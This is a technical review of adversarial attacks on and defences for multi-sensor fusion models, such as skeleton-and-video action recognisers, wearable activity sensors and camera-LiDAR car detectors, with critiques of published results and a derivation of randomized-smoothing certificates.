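In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the largest change in the score is ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average weight. If m is about 1/√n, which keeps scores for ordinary inputs similar in size, the largest change is ε·√n. With ε at 8/255, that is about 69 for the video and 1.5 for the skeleton. These figures are rough because real networks aren't linear, but the skeleton could look much sturdier just because it has fewer inputs.

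How far an attack can move a joint also depends on the scale of the coordinates, which Liu and colleagues don't state. A limit of 8/255 allows a shift of up to 3 centimetres along each axis if one unit is a metre, or 6 centimetres if one unit is 2 metres.

The search may also have been too short. On NTU RGB+D, doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 cut accuracy under the skeleton attack from 25.18% to 11.84%, so 10 steps had not found the worst perturbation. However, the attack had no limits on bone length or smoothness, which would have weakened it, and some of its changes may have been easy to see.

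Skeleton models still fail often when attacks are limited by how the changes look. Wang, He and colleagues attacked models that use only skeletons, trying to make them output a randomly chosen wrong action. They succeeded in more than 70% of cases on average, although getting a jump classified as putting on a shoe was extremely difficult. In untargeted attacks, which are easier because any wrong action counts, some models classified standing up as putting on a shoe.

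Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that such attacks are still too visible. Earlier methods keep the altered motion close to the original, but natural motions are sparse among all possible motions, so a motion close to a natural one may still look wrong. Noisy datasets have helped hide this problem. Tracking errors make bones change length even in the original NTU RGB+D skeletons.

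Chang and colleagues instead require altered motions to look as natural as real ones. They guide the changes with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to generate realistic motion. In their user study, people found these changes harder to notice than those made by earlier attacks. A motion can look natural and still differ a lot from the original, so a limit on the distance between the two could rule out the attacks that are hardest to notice.

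The 2024 comparison therefore supports only the claim that skeletons withstand numerical changes of equal size better than video does. It doesn't show that skeletons are safer against an attacker who only has to avoid being noticed.

### A defence that reweights the inputs

Liu and colleagues used their finding to design a defence, the attention-based modality reweighter. It multiplies each input's features by learned weights:

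new z₁ = w₁ ⊙ z₁ and new z₂ = w₂ ⊙ z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the video and skeleton features. The idea is that training on attacked examples will give more weight to the features that hold up better. An extra classifier also predicts the action from the reweighted features, which pushes the network to learn useful features before its last layer. The training loss is

(loss on clean data) + λ · (loss on attacked data + average loss of the extra classifiers)

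where λ sets the balance. The table compares this defence with ordinary training and with adversarial training on one or both inputs. All the attacks use 20 steps of PGD, and the figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Video attacked | Skeleton attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB+D | Ordinary | 88.09 | 2.09 | 11.84 | 0.15 |
| NTU RGB+D | Attacked video | 75.59 | 75.59 | 4.75 | 4.74 |
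| NTU RGB+D | Attacked skeletons | 78.44 | 2.09 | 78.31 | 2.06 |
| NTU RGB+D | Both attacked | 61.42 | 61.41 | 40.41 | 40.32 |
| NTU RGB+D | Reweighter | 81.65 | 68.54 | 80.40 | 66.52 |
| iMiGUE | Both attacked | 39.01 | 39.01 | 31.89 | 31.95 |
| iMiGUE | Reweighter | 43.89 | 43.89 | 32.85 | 32.94 |

With both inputs attacked on NTU RGB+D, the reweighter reached 66.52% accuracy, compared with 40.32% for ordinary adversarial training on both inputs. On iMiGUE, the gain was only one percentage point.

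The 43.77% improvement on NTU RGB+D claimed in the abstract is in a composite score, not accuracy. The score is a model's clean accuracy plus its average accuracy under the three attacks, minus the same sum for the undefended model. The reweighter scored 60.69, which is 43.77 points above the best earlier defence, at 16.92.

Some of the models seem to have become robust by ignoring the video. After training on attacked video, one model had an accuracy of 75.59% whether the video was clean or attacked. A model that still used the video would almost certainly have misclassified at least a few more clips when the video was attacked. The reweighter shows the same pattern on iMiGUE, where its accuracy of 43.89% is also close to the 46.86% of a model that uses only skeletons.

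The learned weights probably explain little of the improvement. On average, the skeleton's weights were at most 7% larger than the video's. Both sets of weights are also fixed after training, so they can't adjust when an attacker changes one of the inputs.

The balance between clean and attacked examples may matter more. Ordinary adversarial training used only attacked examples, while the reweighter's loss also included clean ones. When Liu and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.1 on iMiGUE, clean accuracy rose from 43.89% to 60.25%, while accuracy with both inputs attacked stayed almost the same, at 32.02%. They didn't test adversarial training on the same mix of examples without the reweighter, so the reweighter's contribution is unclear.

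### Controlling one wearable device

An attacker may be able to take over one wearable device but not read the others. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) tested this on MHealth, a dataset of ten people doing 12 activities. Devices on each person's chest, right wrist and left ankle recorded acceleration and other signals 50 times a second. The model takes all the readings as one input, so it uses early fusion.

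Kurniawan and colleagues studied an attacker who controlled only the ankle device and wanted the model to report a particular wrong activity. They trained a network in advance to turn ankle readings into perturbations. This training also required readings from the chest and wrist. In the easiest case, the attacker had real ones. Otherwise, a second network, trained on data from either five or three other people, estimated them from the ankle readings.

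When the attacker had the real readings, more than half the attacks succeeded even for the hardest pair of activities. Every attempt to make raising the arms look like bending the knees succeeded, but making jogging look like running was much harder. Attacks succeeded less often as the attacker's guesses at the readings got worse. With guesses based on data from three people, the attacker could still usually make raising the arms look like walking, but mostly failed to make it look like jogging or jumping.

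Kurniawan and colleagues explain the difference by measuring how much each signal contributed to the model's answer. In some attacks, the false ankle readings made genuine readings from the chest and wrist count towards the wrong activity, which required the attacker to know those genuine readings accurately. In others, the ankle signals outweighed the rest, so poor guesses of the other readings were enough. Late fusion would block attacks that make genuine readings count towards the wrong activity, but the ankle could still outweigh the other devices unless the combining rule limited its influence.

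The ankle was also a favourable target for the attacker. A model that used only the ankle device recognised at least 93% of examples of every activity except standing, where it recognised 88%. The wrist model recognised only 53% of walking, and the chest model only 48% of standing. Taking over the wrist or chest device instead might have done less damage. Kurniawan and colleagues give a budget of 0.3 without stating the scale of the signals, which makes it hard to judge how visible the changes were.

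A later preprint, *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues, 2025), reports higher success rates. It also used early fusion and MHealth, but gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and its inputs. Success rates ranged from 91.00% for the wrist magnetometer, which measures magnetic fields, to 99.83% for the ankle accelerometer. These figures are less reliable because the paper has not been peer reviewed and gives the model's clean accuracy as both 94.3% and 98.22%.

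The budget was 0.6 on signals that the preprint describes as scaled from 0 to 1, so the attacker could move a reading by more than half its range. The preprint calls the changes stealthy, at 1.7% of the data range. It gets this figure by dividing the average L₂ norm of a whole perturbation, 23.1, by a range of 1,359.75, but signals scaled from 0 to 1 can't have a range that large. A three-axis sensor with 500 readings per axis has 1,500 values, so a norm of 23.1 means a typical change of 23.1/√1,500, or about 0.6 per value, which is nearly the whole budget almost everywhere.

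Both studies changed stored data. The 2026 survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reviewed 127 papers and found none that physically validated attacks on wearable inertial units.

### When two inputs share a sensor

A skeleton and a video may look like separate sources even when software computes the skeleton from the video. Let T be the skeleton tracker and x₁ the video. The model then computes f(x₁, T(x₁)), and an attack on the camera becomes

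maximise L(f(x₁ + δ, T(x₁ + δ)), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The same δ appears twice, so a single change to the video can alter both inputs. The attacker has less freedom than in an ordinary joint attack, because the skeleton can change only in ways the tracker would produce. A perturbation that fools the video network also may not affect the tracker.

The inputs depend on each other more in some datasets than in others. NTU RGB+D takes its joints from a Kinect, which has a colour camera and a depth sensor and tracks the body from depth. Editing the colour video wouldn't change those skeletons, but tampering with the depth data could. Berkeley MHAD, another action dataset, takes its joints from a motion-capture system that tracks markers on the body separately from the video. iMiGUE is a collection of video clips, so its skeletons probably come from the video frames themselves.

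On iMiGUE, the model with the reweighter kept its full 43.89% accuracy when the video was attacked, apparently by relying on clean skeletons. In a real system, the skeleton tracker might also receive the attacked video, which could corrupt the skeletons. Liu and colleagues changed the two inputs separately and didn't test this.

A shared camera weakens late fusion in particular. Suppose three networks vote on whether someone has fallen, using video, a skeleton and a wrist-worn inertial unit, and all three are right without an attack. If their sensors are separate, an attacker who reaches one sensor can change only one vote, so the majority is still right. If the skeleton instead comes from the video, an attack on the camera can change two votes. If it fools the video network in 90% of clips and the skeleton network in 60%, both are wrong in at least 50% of clips, and so is the majority vote.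 Counting the camera's two votes as one would be more accurate, but it leaves two sources that can tie.

An inertial unit doesn't share this weakness, because changing a camera's images doesn't affect the acceleration of a wrist. However, the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer often sit in the same device, so an attacker who takes over that device can change all three sensors' readings. The 2025 preprint divides MHealth's signals into eight sensor groups, but they come from only three devices.

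### Would late fusion help?

A short search found no study that compares fusion points under attack on NTU RGB+D, UTD-MHAD (which pairs Kinect recordings with a wearable inertial unit) or similar data. Late fusion did best when Yang and colleagues attacked video frames and when Li and colleagues attacked the sound in video clips, but neither test included skeleton data or body-worn sensors. According to *RCMCL* (2025), which proposes a training method for action recognition, recent work on robust fusion deals especially with missing or noisy inputs.

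The single-device results of Kurniawan and colleagues allow a rough estimate for MHealth. If the chest, wrist and ankle models vote and an attacker always makes the ankle model wrong, the correct activity gets a majority only when the chest and wrist models are both right. The last column gives the possible range for how often that happens, which depends on how often their errors coincide.

| Activity | Wrist model right | Chest model right | Both right |
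|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Cycling | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Climbing stairs | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| Bending the knees | 80% | 66% | 46–66% |
| Sitting | 96% | 54% | 50–54% |
| Walking | 53% | 98% | 51–53% |
| Standing | 100% | 48% | 48% |

Voting would almost completely protect the recognition of lying down, cycling and climbing stairs, but would produce a correct majority only about half the time for sitting, walking and standing. Averaging probabilities might do better for walking, if the chest model's confidence is high enough to outweigh the other two models.

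## Which defences work, and at which fusion point?

The best published results for defending a fused model come from mid fusion. Yang and colleagues trained a small network to compare the sensors' features, predict which sensor an attacker had changed and keep most of its data out of the result. With the camera attacked, the defended model's average precision for cars on KITTI was 85.1%, compared with 14.3% for an ordinary model. Adversarial training, the usual defence for single-sensor models, helped Wang and colleagues' driving detectors much less and sometimes made them easier to attack.

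### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training looks for model parameters, θ, that make the loss small on clean data. Adversarial training tries to make it small on the worst data an attacker could produce. If the attacker can change only the camera image, the goal is to

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ₁ of L(f(x₁ + δ₁, x₂), y) ], subject to ‖δ₁‖ ≤ ε₁

This is a min-max problem. An attack first searches for the perturbation that most raises the current model's loss, and training then adjusts θ to lower the loss on that perturbed example. The two steps repeat because each update to the model changes which perturbation is worst.

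With several sensors, the designer has to decide what the attack may change. Joint training takes the maximum over δ₁ and δ₂ together. Another option is to attack the sensors one at a time and add up the losses:

max over δ₁ of L(f(x₁ + δ₁, x₂), y) + max over δ₂ of L(f(x₁, x₂ + δ₂), y)

If adversarial training perturbs only the camera data, the model can lower its loss by relying more on LiDAR, which is always clean. Suppose a score gives each sensor a weight of 0.5, and training changes the weights to 0.2 for the camera and 0.8 for LiDAR. An attack that shifts the camera's evidence by 1 then changes the score by 0.2 instead of 0.5, but the same shift in the LiDAR evidence changes it by 0.8. Alternating the attacks between sensors during training penalises heavy reliance on either one and gives the model examples in which one sensor is wrong and the other is right.

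Wang and colleagues tried single-sensor and joint training on their early-fusion and mid-fusion detectors. Training on camera attacks largely removed early fusion's advantage under those attacks, mostly because early fusion got worse. Training on full-image attacks cut its clean mAP on Waymo from 0.361 to 0.200, below the LiDAR-only model's 0.238. Removing the camera would therefore have given better detection and complete protection against camera attacks.

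After training on camera attacks, the early-fusion model became less robust to them, except at attack budgets so large that every model did very badly. The mid-fusion model became more robust to full-image attacks, but not to attacks confined to the cars.

Training on attacks against one sensor also tended to reduce robustness to attacks on the other. Training on full-image attacks made both designs much more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks. Training on LiDAR attacks usually made them somewhat more vulnerable to camera attacks, though it made early fusion clearly more robust to attacks on the full point cloud.

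A shift in reliance from one sensor to the other could explain the cross-sensor harm, but not why early fusion also became more vulnerable to camera attacks. That was possibly because Wang and colleagues trained with a single FGSM step to save computation, then tested with PGD. A model can learn to resist a single step without learning to resist PGD's longer search. The trained model did resist perturbations transferred from a camera-only model better than before, so the training may still help against an attacker who doesn't have the fused model's parameters.

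Joint training produced better results, but the gains were small. Early fusion became slightly more robust than the original model to full-image and full-LiDAR attacks. Mid fusion remained weaker than its original version against camera attacks, and both designs became less robust to LiDAR attacks confined to the cars. Kim and Ghosh's linear analysis had suggested that joint training could achieve more.

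### The region attacked in training

The choice of region affected the outcome about as much as the choice of sensor. The table shows clean mAP on KITTI after each kind of training. AVOD's scores cover only cars, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Training attacks | Early | Mid | AVOD (mid) | Camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | 0.450 | 0.744 | 0.441 |
| Full image | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.685 | 0.346 |
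| Cars in the image | 0.441 | 0.422 | 0.709 | 0.380 |
| Full LiDAR | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.653 | – |
| Cars in the LiDAR data | 0.412 | 0.417 | 0.699 | – |
| Both sensors, full | 0.424 | 0.405 | 0.672 | – |
| Both sensors, cars only | 0.446 | 0.428 | 0.713 | – |

Confining the attacks to cars preserved more clean performance in every case. Full-image training also did much less harm on KITTI than on Waymo, lowering the early-fusion model's clean score by 14% compared with 45%, so the fall to 0.200 isn't typical.

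On Waymo, models trained on full-image attacks were not much more robust to those attacks than models trained on car-only attacks, and they were much less robust to car-only attacks. With joint training, the car-only version did better in almost every test, including attacks on the full image and the full point cloud.

This is surprising because a car-only perturbation is a special case of a full-image one, so training that kept the loss low for every full-image perturbation would also keep it low for every car-only one. That reasoning doesn't apply here because training didn't bring the worst-case loss down.

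Wang and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker. In one example, after full-image training, the mid-fusion model drew a box much larger than the car. A box twice as wide and twice as high as the correct one contains the whole car, but the intersection over union of the two boxes is only 0.25, too low for most detection tests. The model had learned to predict oversized boxes that were likely to contain the car but were of little use for locating its edges.

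However, training on car-only attacks would not include anything like the road patch that Cheng and colleagues used against BEVFusion, because that patch lies outside every car's box.

### Predicting which sensor an attacker changed

Yang and colleagues keep the encoders fixed and train only the parts that come after them. Their defence starts with an ordinary mid-fusion model for three sensors, already trained on clean data, whose encoders produce features z₁, z₂ and z₃. They add an "odd-one-out" network that takes all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities. The first three, o₁ to o₃, are the probabilities that an attacker changed each sensor's data, and o₄ is the probability that all the data are clean.

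The model then merges the features in four separate branches. Three of these each leave out one sensor, and the fourth uses all of them. The result is a weighted sum:

z = o₁·e₁(z₂, z₃) + o₂·e₂(z₁, z₃) + o₃·e₃(z₁, z₂) + o₄·e₄(z₁, z₂, z₃)

Suppose the first sensor is the camera, and o₁ is the network's estimated probability that an attacker changed its data. If o₁ is 1, the model uses only the branch without the camera. If o₁ is 0.94 and the other probabilities are 0.02 each, the camera's features still enter through three branches with a combined weight of 0.06. The defence therefore reduces a suspect sensor's influence but does not always remove it.

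For each training example, Yang and colleagues run the model once on clean data and once for each sensor, with that sensor attacked. The attack is ten-step PGD against the complete defended model, except for text, where the attack replaces a word. Since they know which sensor they changed, they can train the odd-one-out network without extra labels. Each update lowers both the detection loss and the main-task loss.

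Freezing the encoders preserves what they learned from clean data and can greatly reduce the compute needed for training. On KITTI, only 6.8 million of the model's roughly 208 million parameters change. The reduction is much smaller on EPIC-Kitchens, where the fusion network has 57.9 million parameters and the encoders only 30.8 million.

The next table compares the defence with two earlier approaches that Yang and colleagues retrained on the same kinds of attack. One uses Kim and Ghosh's layer for mixing features, and the other uses a gate. The last column gives results for a clean model trained without the attacked modality. All figures are percentages, measuring accuracy for verbs and reviews, and average precision for cars.

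| Task and attacked modality | Ordinary mid fusion | Mixing layer | Gate | Odd-one-out | Modality removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking verbs, colour frames | 0.1 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 55.8 |
| Cooking verbs, motion | 0.2 | 25.4 | 35.9 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Cooking verbs, sound | 0.1 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Cars, camera | 14.3 | 4.0 | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Cars, LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 6.8 | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
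| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6 | 9.4 | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
| Film reviews, audio | 56.9 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews, text | 39.5 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Yang and colleagues report gains over the better earlier method of 7.8–25.2 percentage points on EPIC-Kitchens, 19.7–48.2 on KITTI and 1.6–6.7 on MOSI, the film-review dataset. The 25.2-point gain on EPIC-Kitchens was in verb accuracy with the sound attacked, which rose from 21.3% to 46.5%. The 1.6 for MOSI appears to be an error, since the smallest gain under attack in the detailed results is 2.55 points.

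Performance on clean data hardly changed. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 61.5% on verbs and from 79.8% to 82.0% on reviews, while average precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 90.6%. That drop is about as large as the variation in KITTI scores across three splits of the validation data.

Training on attacked examples doesn't explain the results by itself. The model with the mixing layer was also trained on them, yet it detected cars less well under a camera attack than the undefended model did. Detecting the attacked sensor was essential on both tasks. When Yang and colleagues replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one, accuracy under attack fell to zero on EPIC-Kitchens, and average precision for cars fell to between 1.1% and 17.9% on KITTI.

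It mattered less on the film reviews. When the audio was attacked, accuracy was 74.5% with the random network and 73.2% with the full defence. When the text was attacked, it was 63.0% with the random network and 66.1% with the full defence. Most of the improvement on these attacks therefore came from training the fusion layers on attacked examples.

### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacks in the table used full knowledge of the defended model, including the odd-one-out network, so an attacker could look for perturbations that both cause a wrong answer and avoid detection. This test provides much stronger evidence than one using perturbations designed for the undefended model.

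But the search may have been too short, as it was in Liu and colleagues' skeleton tests, which used ten PGD steps. The defence may also make the search harder, because once o₁ is close to 1, further changes to the first sensor barely affect the output. PGD then has little gradient to follow, even if a successful perturbation exists. Longer searches from many starting points would help to rule out these problems.

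Yang and colleagues did try other kinds of attack on EPIC-Kitchens. The table gives the defended model's accuracy on verbs.

| Attack | Colour frames | Motion | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the input | 48.0% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| Transferred from a single-modality model | 58.0% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| PGD on the features | 53.6% | 48.7% | 50.7% |
| Targeted at a random wrong action | 45.1% | 51.5% | 56.6% |

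Transferred perturbations did less damage than direct ones, so this check gives no sign that the direct search failed. The check is weak, though, because the attacker didn't design the transferred perturbations to avoid detection. The feature and targeted attacks are also weaker evidence than they appear. Clean accuracy differs slightly between those tests and the main one, which suggests the researchers trained a separate model for each attack. If so, the results don't show that a defence trained against one attack withstands another.

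Yang and colleagues also compared their defence with adversarial training of the entire film-review model. The adversarially trained model did slightly better than the odd-one-out defence under attack, scoring between 69.9% and 74.4%, but much worse on clean data, scoring 61.2% compared with 82.0%. They conclude that their method keeps clean accuracy and gives up only a little robustness. But the audio attack, which was designed to lower accuracy, raised the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 13 points. That model may have learned to use traces left by the attack, in which case its scores under attack don't represent real robustness.

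The defence's most serious limitation is its assumption that only one modality is wrong. If an attacker changes two of three modalities in the same way, the model may discard the clean one because it doesn't match the others. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several modalities to future work.

Even an attack on one device could cause this problem in their tasks. The motion frames in EPIC-Kitchens come from the video, so a change to what the camera records could alter both the colour and the motion data. On KITTI, the stereo depth map also comes from camera images, probably including the one used as the colour input. The experiments altered each input separately, so the 85.1% for cars doesn't show how the model would perform with a printed patch in front of the camera.

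### Why a third sensor helps

Suppose a camera detector reports a pedestrian and a LiDAR detector reports an empty road. Each is wrong 1% of the time, their errors are independent, and the prior chance of a pedestrian is 50%. The chance that the camera is wrong and the LiDAR is right is 0.01 × 0.99, the same as the chance of the reverse. The disagreement therefore shows that one detector is wrong, but not which one. Zhou and colleagues point out the same limitation for cameras and radar.

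Now suppose a radar with the same error rate also reports an empty road. There are two explanations:

- The camera alone is wrong: 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0098
- The LiDAR and radar are both wrong: 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The first is 99 times as likely. This advantage depends entirely on the LiDAR and radar failing independently. If they always fail together, the radar adds no information and the odds are even again.

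When two sensors disagree, a defender needs other evidence to decide which to trust, such as data that look unnatural on their own or conflict with earlier frames. A car could also respond without deciding, for instance by slowing down whenever its camera and LiDAR disagree about an obstacle, but an attacker could then make it slow down at will. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future camera-radar models could use consistency checks, fusion that adapts to unreliable data and switching to a backup.

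Three sensors help only if their information overlaps. The odd-one-out network's results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues tested the network on features taken directly from the encoders, then on comparisons of single-modality predictions, such as class scores or boxes. Random guessing among the four possible answers would be right 25% of the time.

| Task | What the network used | Clean data recognised as clean | Attacked modality identified |
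|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking actions | Features | 66.8% | 73.4–88.6% |
| Cooking actions | Predictions | 55.9% | 41.3–54.7% |
| Driving | Features | 96.2% | 93.5–98.2% |
| Driving | Predictions | 91.9% | 86.8–94.4% |
| Film reviews | Features | 94.8% | 86.4–95.3% |
| Film reviews | Predictions | 80.3% | 78.5–90.4% |

Detection worked best on the driving data, where each modality is almost enough on its own. It was harder on the cooking videos, where sound, motion and appearance give different information about an action. The network wrongly flagged about a third of the clean cases there as attacks, but this did little harm because the model could recognise most verbs from any two modalities.

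Overlap may not be the whole explanation. An attack can leave unusual patterns in a sensor's features, and the network might detect these without comparing sensors. Replacing one sensor's data with clean data from another scene would test this. A network that compares the sensors should still detect the mismatch, while one that relies on traces of an attack would not. Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

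Consistency checks also can't detect attacks that keep the sensors consistent, such as Hallyburton and colleagues' false LiDAR points or a specially shaped object.

### Balancing the sensors

Yang, Wei and colleagues designed Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) for models that rely too heavily on one sensor. It aims to raise the researchers' lower bound on how large an attack must be to succeed by improving the sensors' margins and adjusting their weights.

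In an ordinary classifier, the same numbers determine both the margins and the weights, so improving one can worsen the other. CRMT separates them. For each sensor, it gives every class a direction in feature space at right angles to the other classes' directions, and it stores the sensor's influence on that class as a separate weight.

Training then has two steps. The first trains the whole model with the usual loss plus a penalty:

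log of the sum of e^(−margin), over all sensors and wrong classes

Small margins contribute most to this sum. If the audio margin is 3 and the video margin is 0.5, with only one wrong class, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.61. Video contributes 92% of the total, so improving the video encoder helps most. The second step freezes everything except the sensor weights, which it adjusts to raise the lower bound.

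The table gives accuracy before and after a PGD attack on both inputs, with an L₂ budget of 0.5. Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound combine audio with video, while this version of UCF-101 combines colour frames with motion.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds | UCF-101 | VGGSound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3% → 26.8% | 74.2% → 43.1% | 49.6% → 5.6% |
| CRMT | 75.8% → 46.8% | 78.9% → 43.3% | 52.6% → 12.4% |
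| Adversarial training | 65.6% → 50.7% | 72.8% → 59.8% | 50.9% → 40.9% |
| CRMT and adversarial training | 76.2% → 60.2% | 75.9% → 60.2% | 53.8% → 41.4% |

CRMT improved clean accuracy on all three datasets, but on UCF-101 it made almost no difference under attack. On UCF-101 and VGGSound, adversarial training accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy under attack, and adding CRMT raised it by only about half a point more. The combination was clearly better than adversarial training alone on Kinetics-Sounds, where the ordinary model depended heavily on audio.

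The stronger audio-only attack left the ordinary model 11.0% accurate on Kinetics-Sounds. Under the same attack, the model scored 32.7% with CRMT, 36.9% with adversarial training and 46.4% with both. With no audio, the combined model scored 62.6%, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary one. The combined training taught the model to use video much better, but attacked audio could still override the video.

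CRMT's second step requires separating the sensors' contributions. When Yang, Wei and colleagues applied the method to a transformer in which audio and video affect each other's features, they had to omit that step. Accuracy under PGD on both inputs rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%.

### What each fusion point allows

The table compares the options open to a designer at each fusion point.

| Defence | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion |
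|---|---|---|---|
| Clean each sensor's data | Before fusion | Before fusion | Before fusion |
| Train on attacked examples | Whole network | Whole network, or only the layers after the encoders | Each sensor's network alone, or all together |
| Compare the sensors | Raw readings | Features | Predictions |
| Leave out a suspect sensor | Needs a network that can work without its channels | Use a branch that excludes it | Drop its prediction |
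| Balance the sensors | No separate contributions to adjust | Possible if the last layer adds separate contributions | Adjust the weights of the predictions |

Cleaning the data is the only one of these defences that works in much the same way at every fusion point. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes a 2026 method by El-Fatyany that cleans each sensor's data separately before fusion in a 3D detector, to try to stop a patch in one input from corrupting the combined features. The survey gives no results for the method, so its effectiveness is unclear. A filter that receives only camera data can't use LiDAR to recognise a false object that looks natural in the image.

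The survey lists only one other defence for fused detectors, Wang and colleagues' joint adversarial training. It describes this as a way to counter the harm that training on one sensor does to the other, but doesn't mention that the gains were small.

Early fusion leaves a defender the fewest separate signals to compare, because its first learned layer mixes the sensors' data. The defender can still compare raw readings that measure the same thing. For example, LiDAR and a stereo camera both estimate distance, so software could subtract one depth map from the other. A colour value can't be compared directly with a distance. A designer could add separate encoders to check for disagreement, but that would mean building much of a mid-fusion model.

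Late fusion makes it easy to drop a suspect sensor, but predictions contain less evidence than features for deciding which one to drop. When Yang and colleagues' defence compared predictions instead of features, accuracy on verbs under attack fell from 46.5–48.5% to 31.1–38.7%, and average precision for cars fell from 85.1–89.8% to 77.6–83.1%. Both versions fused features, so these drops come from the change in the odd-one-out network's input.

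Late fusion has an advantage in adversarial training. If a designer trains only the camera detector on attacked images, the LiDAR detector doesn't change, so it can't become more vulnerable in the way Wang and colleagues observed. The complete system could still get worse if the camera detector lost so much accuracy on clean images that it no longer corrected the LiDAR detector's mistakes. Wang and colleagues didn't test late fusion, so it's unknown which effect would be larger.

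## What can be guaranteed mathematically?

A defence that withstands every attack its designers try may still fail against a better one. A robustness certificate instead proves, for a single input, that no perturbation within a stated budget can change the model's answer. That answer may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and proven stable.

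Most certificates for fused models come from randomized smoothing, which requires only the ability to run the model many times.

### Voting under noise

Suppose the street-crossing model chooses between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". With randomized smoothing, the system adds random noise to the colour and depth images, runs the model, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most common answer. An attack changes the images to which the noise is added. If that change is small compared with the noise, the range of noisy images the model sees largely overlaps with the range it would have seen without the attack, so the share of runs that give each answer can't change much.

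*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the certificate for Gaussian noise with the same level across the whole input. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) extends it to noise that differs between parts of the input, which a model with two sensors needs.

Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the camera noise and σ₂ that of the depth noise. Dividing each sensor's data by its own noise level gives noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, and an attack of size

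d = √(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂²)

Let p_A be the winning answer's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's. Along the direction of the attack, the noise follows a standard normal distribution. Let Φ(t) be the probability that it falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse. The worst possible model with a share of p_A gives the winning answer only when the noise falls below Φ⁻¹(p_A), on the side away from the attack. Shifting the noise by d lowers that share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d). By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d). The winner therefore stays ahead as long as

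√(‖δ₁‖²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖²/σ₂²) < ½ · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the right-hand side is 1.28. If the noise levels are 0.25 for the camera and 0.5 for depth, no camera-only attack smaller than 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32 can change the answer, and neither can any depth-only attack smaller than 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. In a joint attack, the changes to both inputs count toward the same limit of 1.28.

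| Size of camera change | Depth change still covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.32 | 0 |

This bound divides each change by a noise level in the same units, so unlike the earlier joint bound from margins and Lipschitz constants, it doesn't depend on whether depth is in metres or centimetres. Reporting one radius for the whole input loses this advantage. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) confirms that the smallest noise level determines that radius, which here is 0.32, so the result leaves out the extra allowance for depth.

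More noise doesn't always give a stronger guarantee. Doubling the depth noise to 1 would double the depth allowance if the winner's share of the vote stayed the same. If that share fell to 0.7, the allowances would drop to 0.13 for the camera and 0.52 for depth.

The true vote shares are also unknown, so the system has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. If 100 runs all agree, the winner's share is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence. With 10,000 unanimous runs, this lower bound rises to 0.9993, and the camera allowance in the two-answer example rises from 0.38 to 0.80.

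### Where the fusion point enters

The formula depends only on the vote shares and the noise, so two models that match on both get the same certificate, wherever they fuse their sensors. If a late-fusion model has a vote share of 0.95 and an early-fusion model has 0.9, the late-fusion model gets a larger camera allowance (0.41 instead of 0.32), but only because it classifies noisy inputs better.

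A certificate that doesn't account for the model's structure can be too cautious. Camera changes can't fool a model that doesn't use the camera, yet with a vote share of 0.9 the formula still covers them only up to 0.32. More camera noise would raise this limit, since the noise wouldn't affect the model's vote.

### Certifying a turned or moved car

A car that turns by 20 degrees changes the camera and LiDAR data far more than these allowances permit. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detectors against such changes. A single number, the angle, describes the whole change, so the method tests closely spaced angles and uses smoothing only to cover the gaps between them.

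A detector produces confidence scores and box coordinates, so Huang and colleagues take the median over the noisy runs instead of a vote. Suppose that between any angle and the nearest tested one, the image changes by at most M₁ and the point cloud by at most M₂. The shift argument then shows that the median confidence at the untested angle is at least as high as a lower percentile at the tested one:

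q = Φ(−√(M₁²/σ₁² + M₂²/σ₂²))

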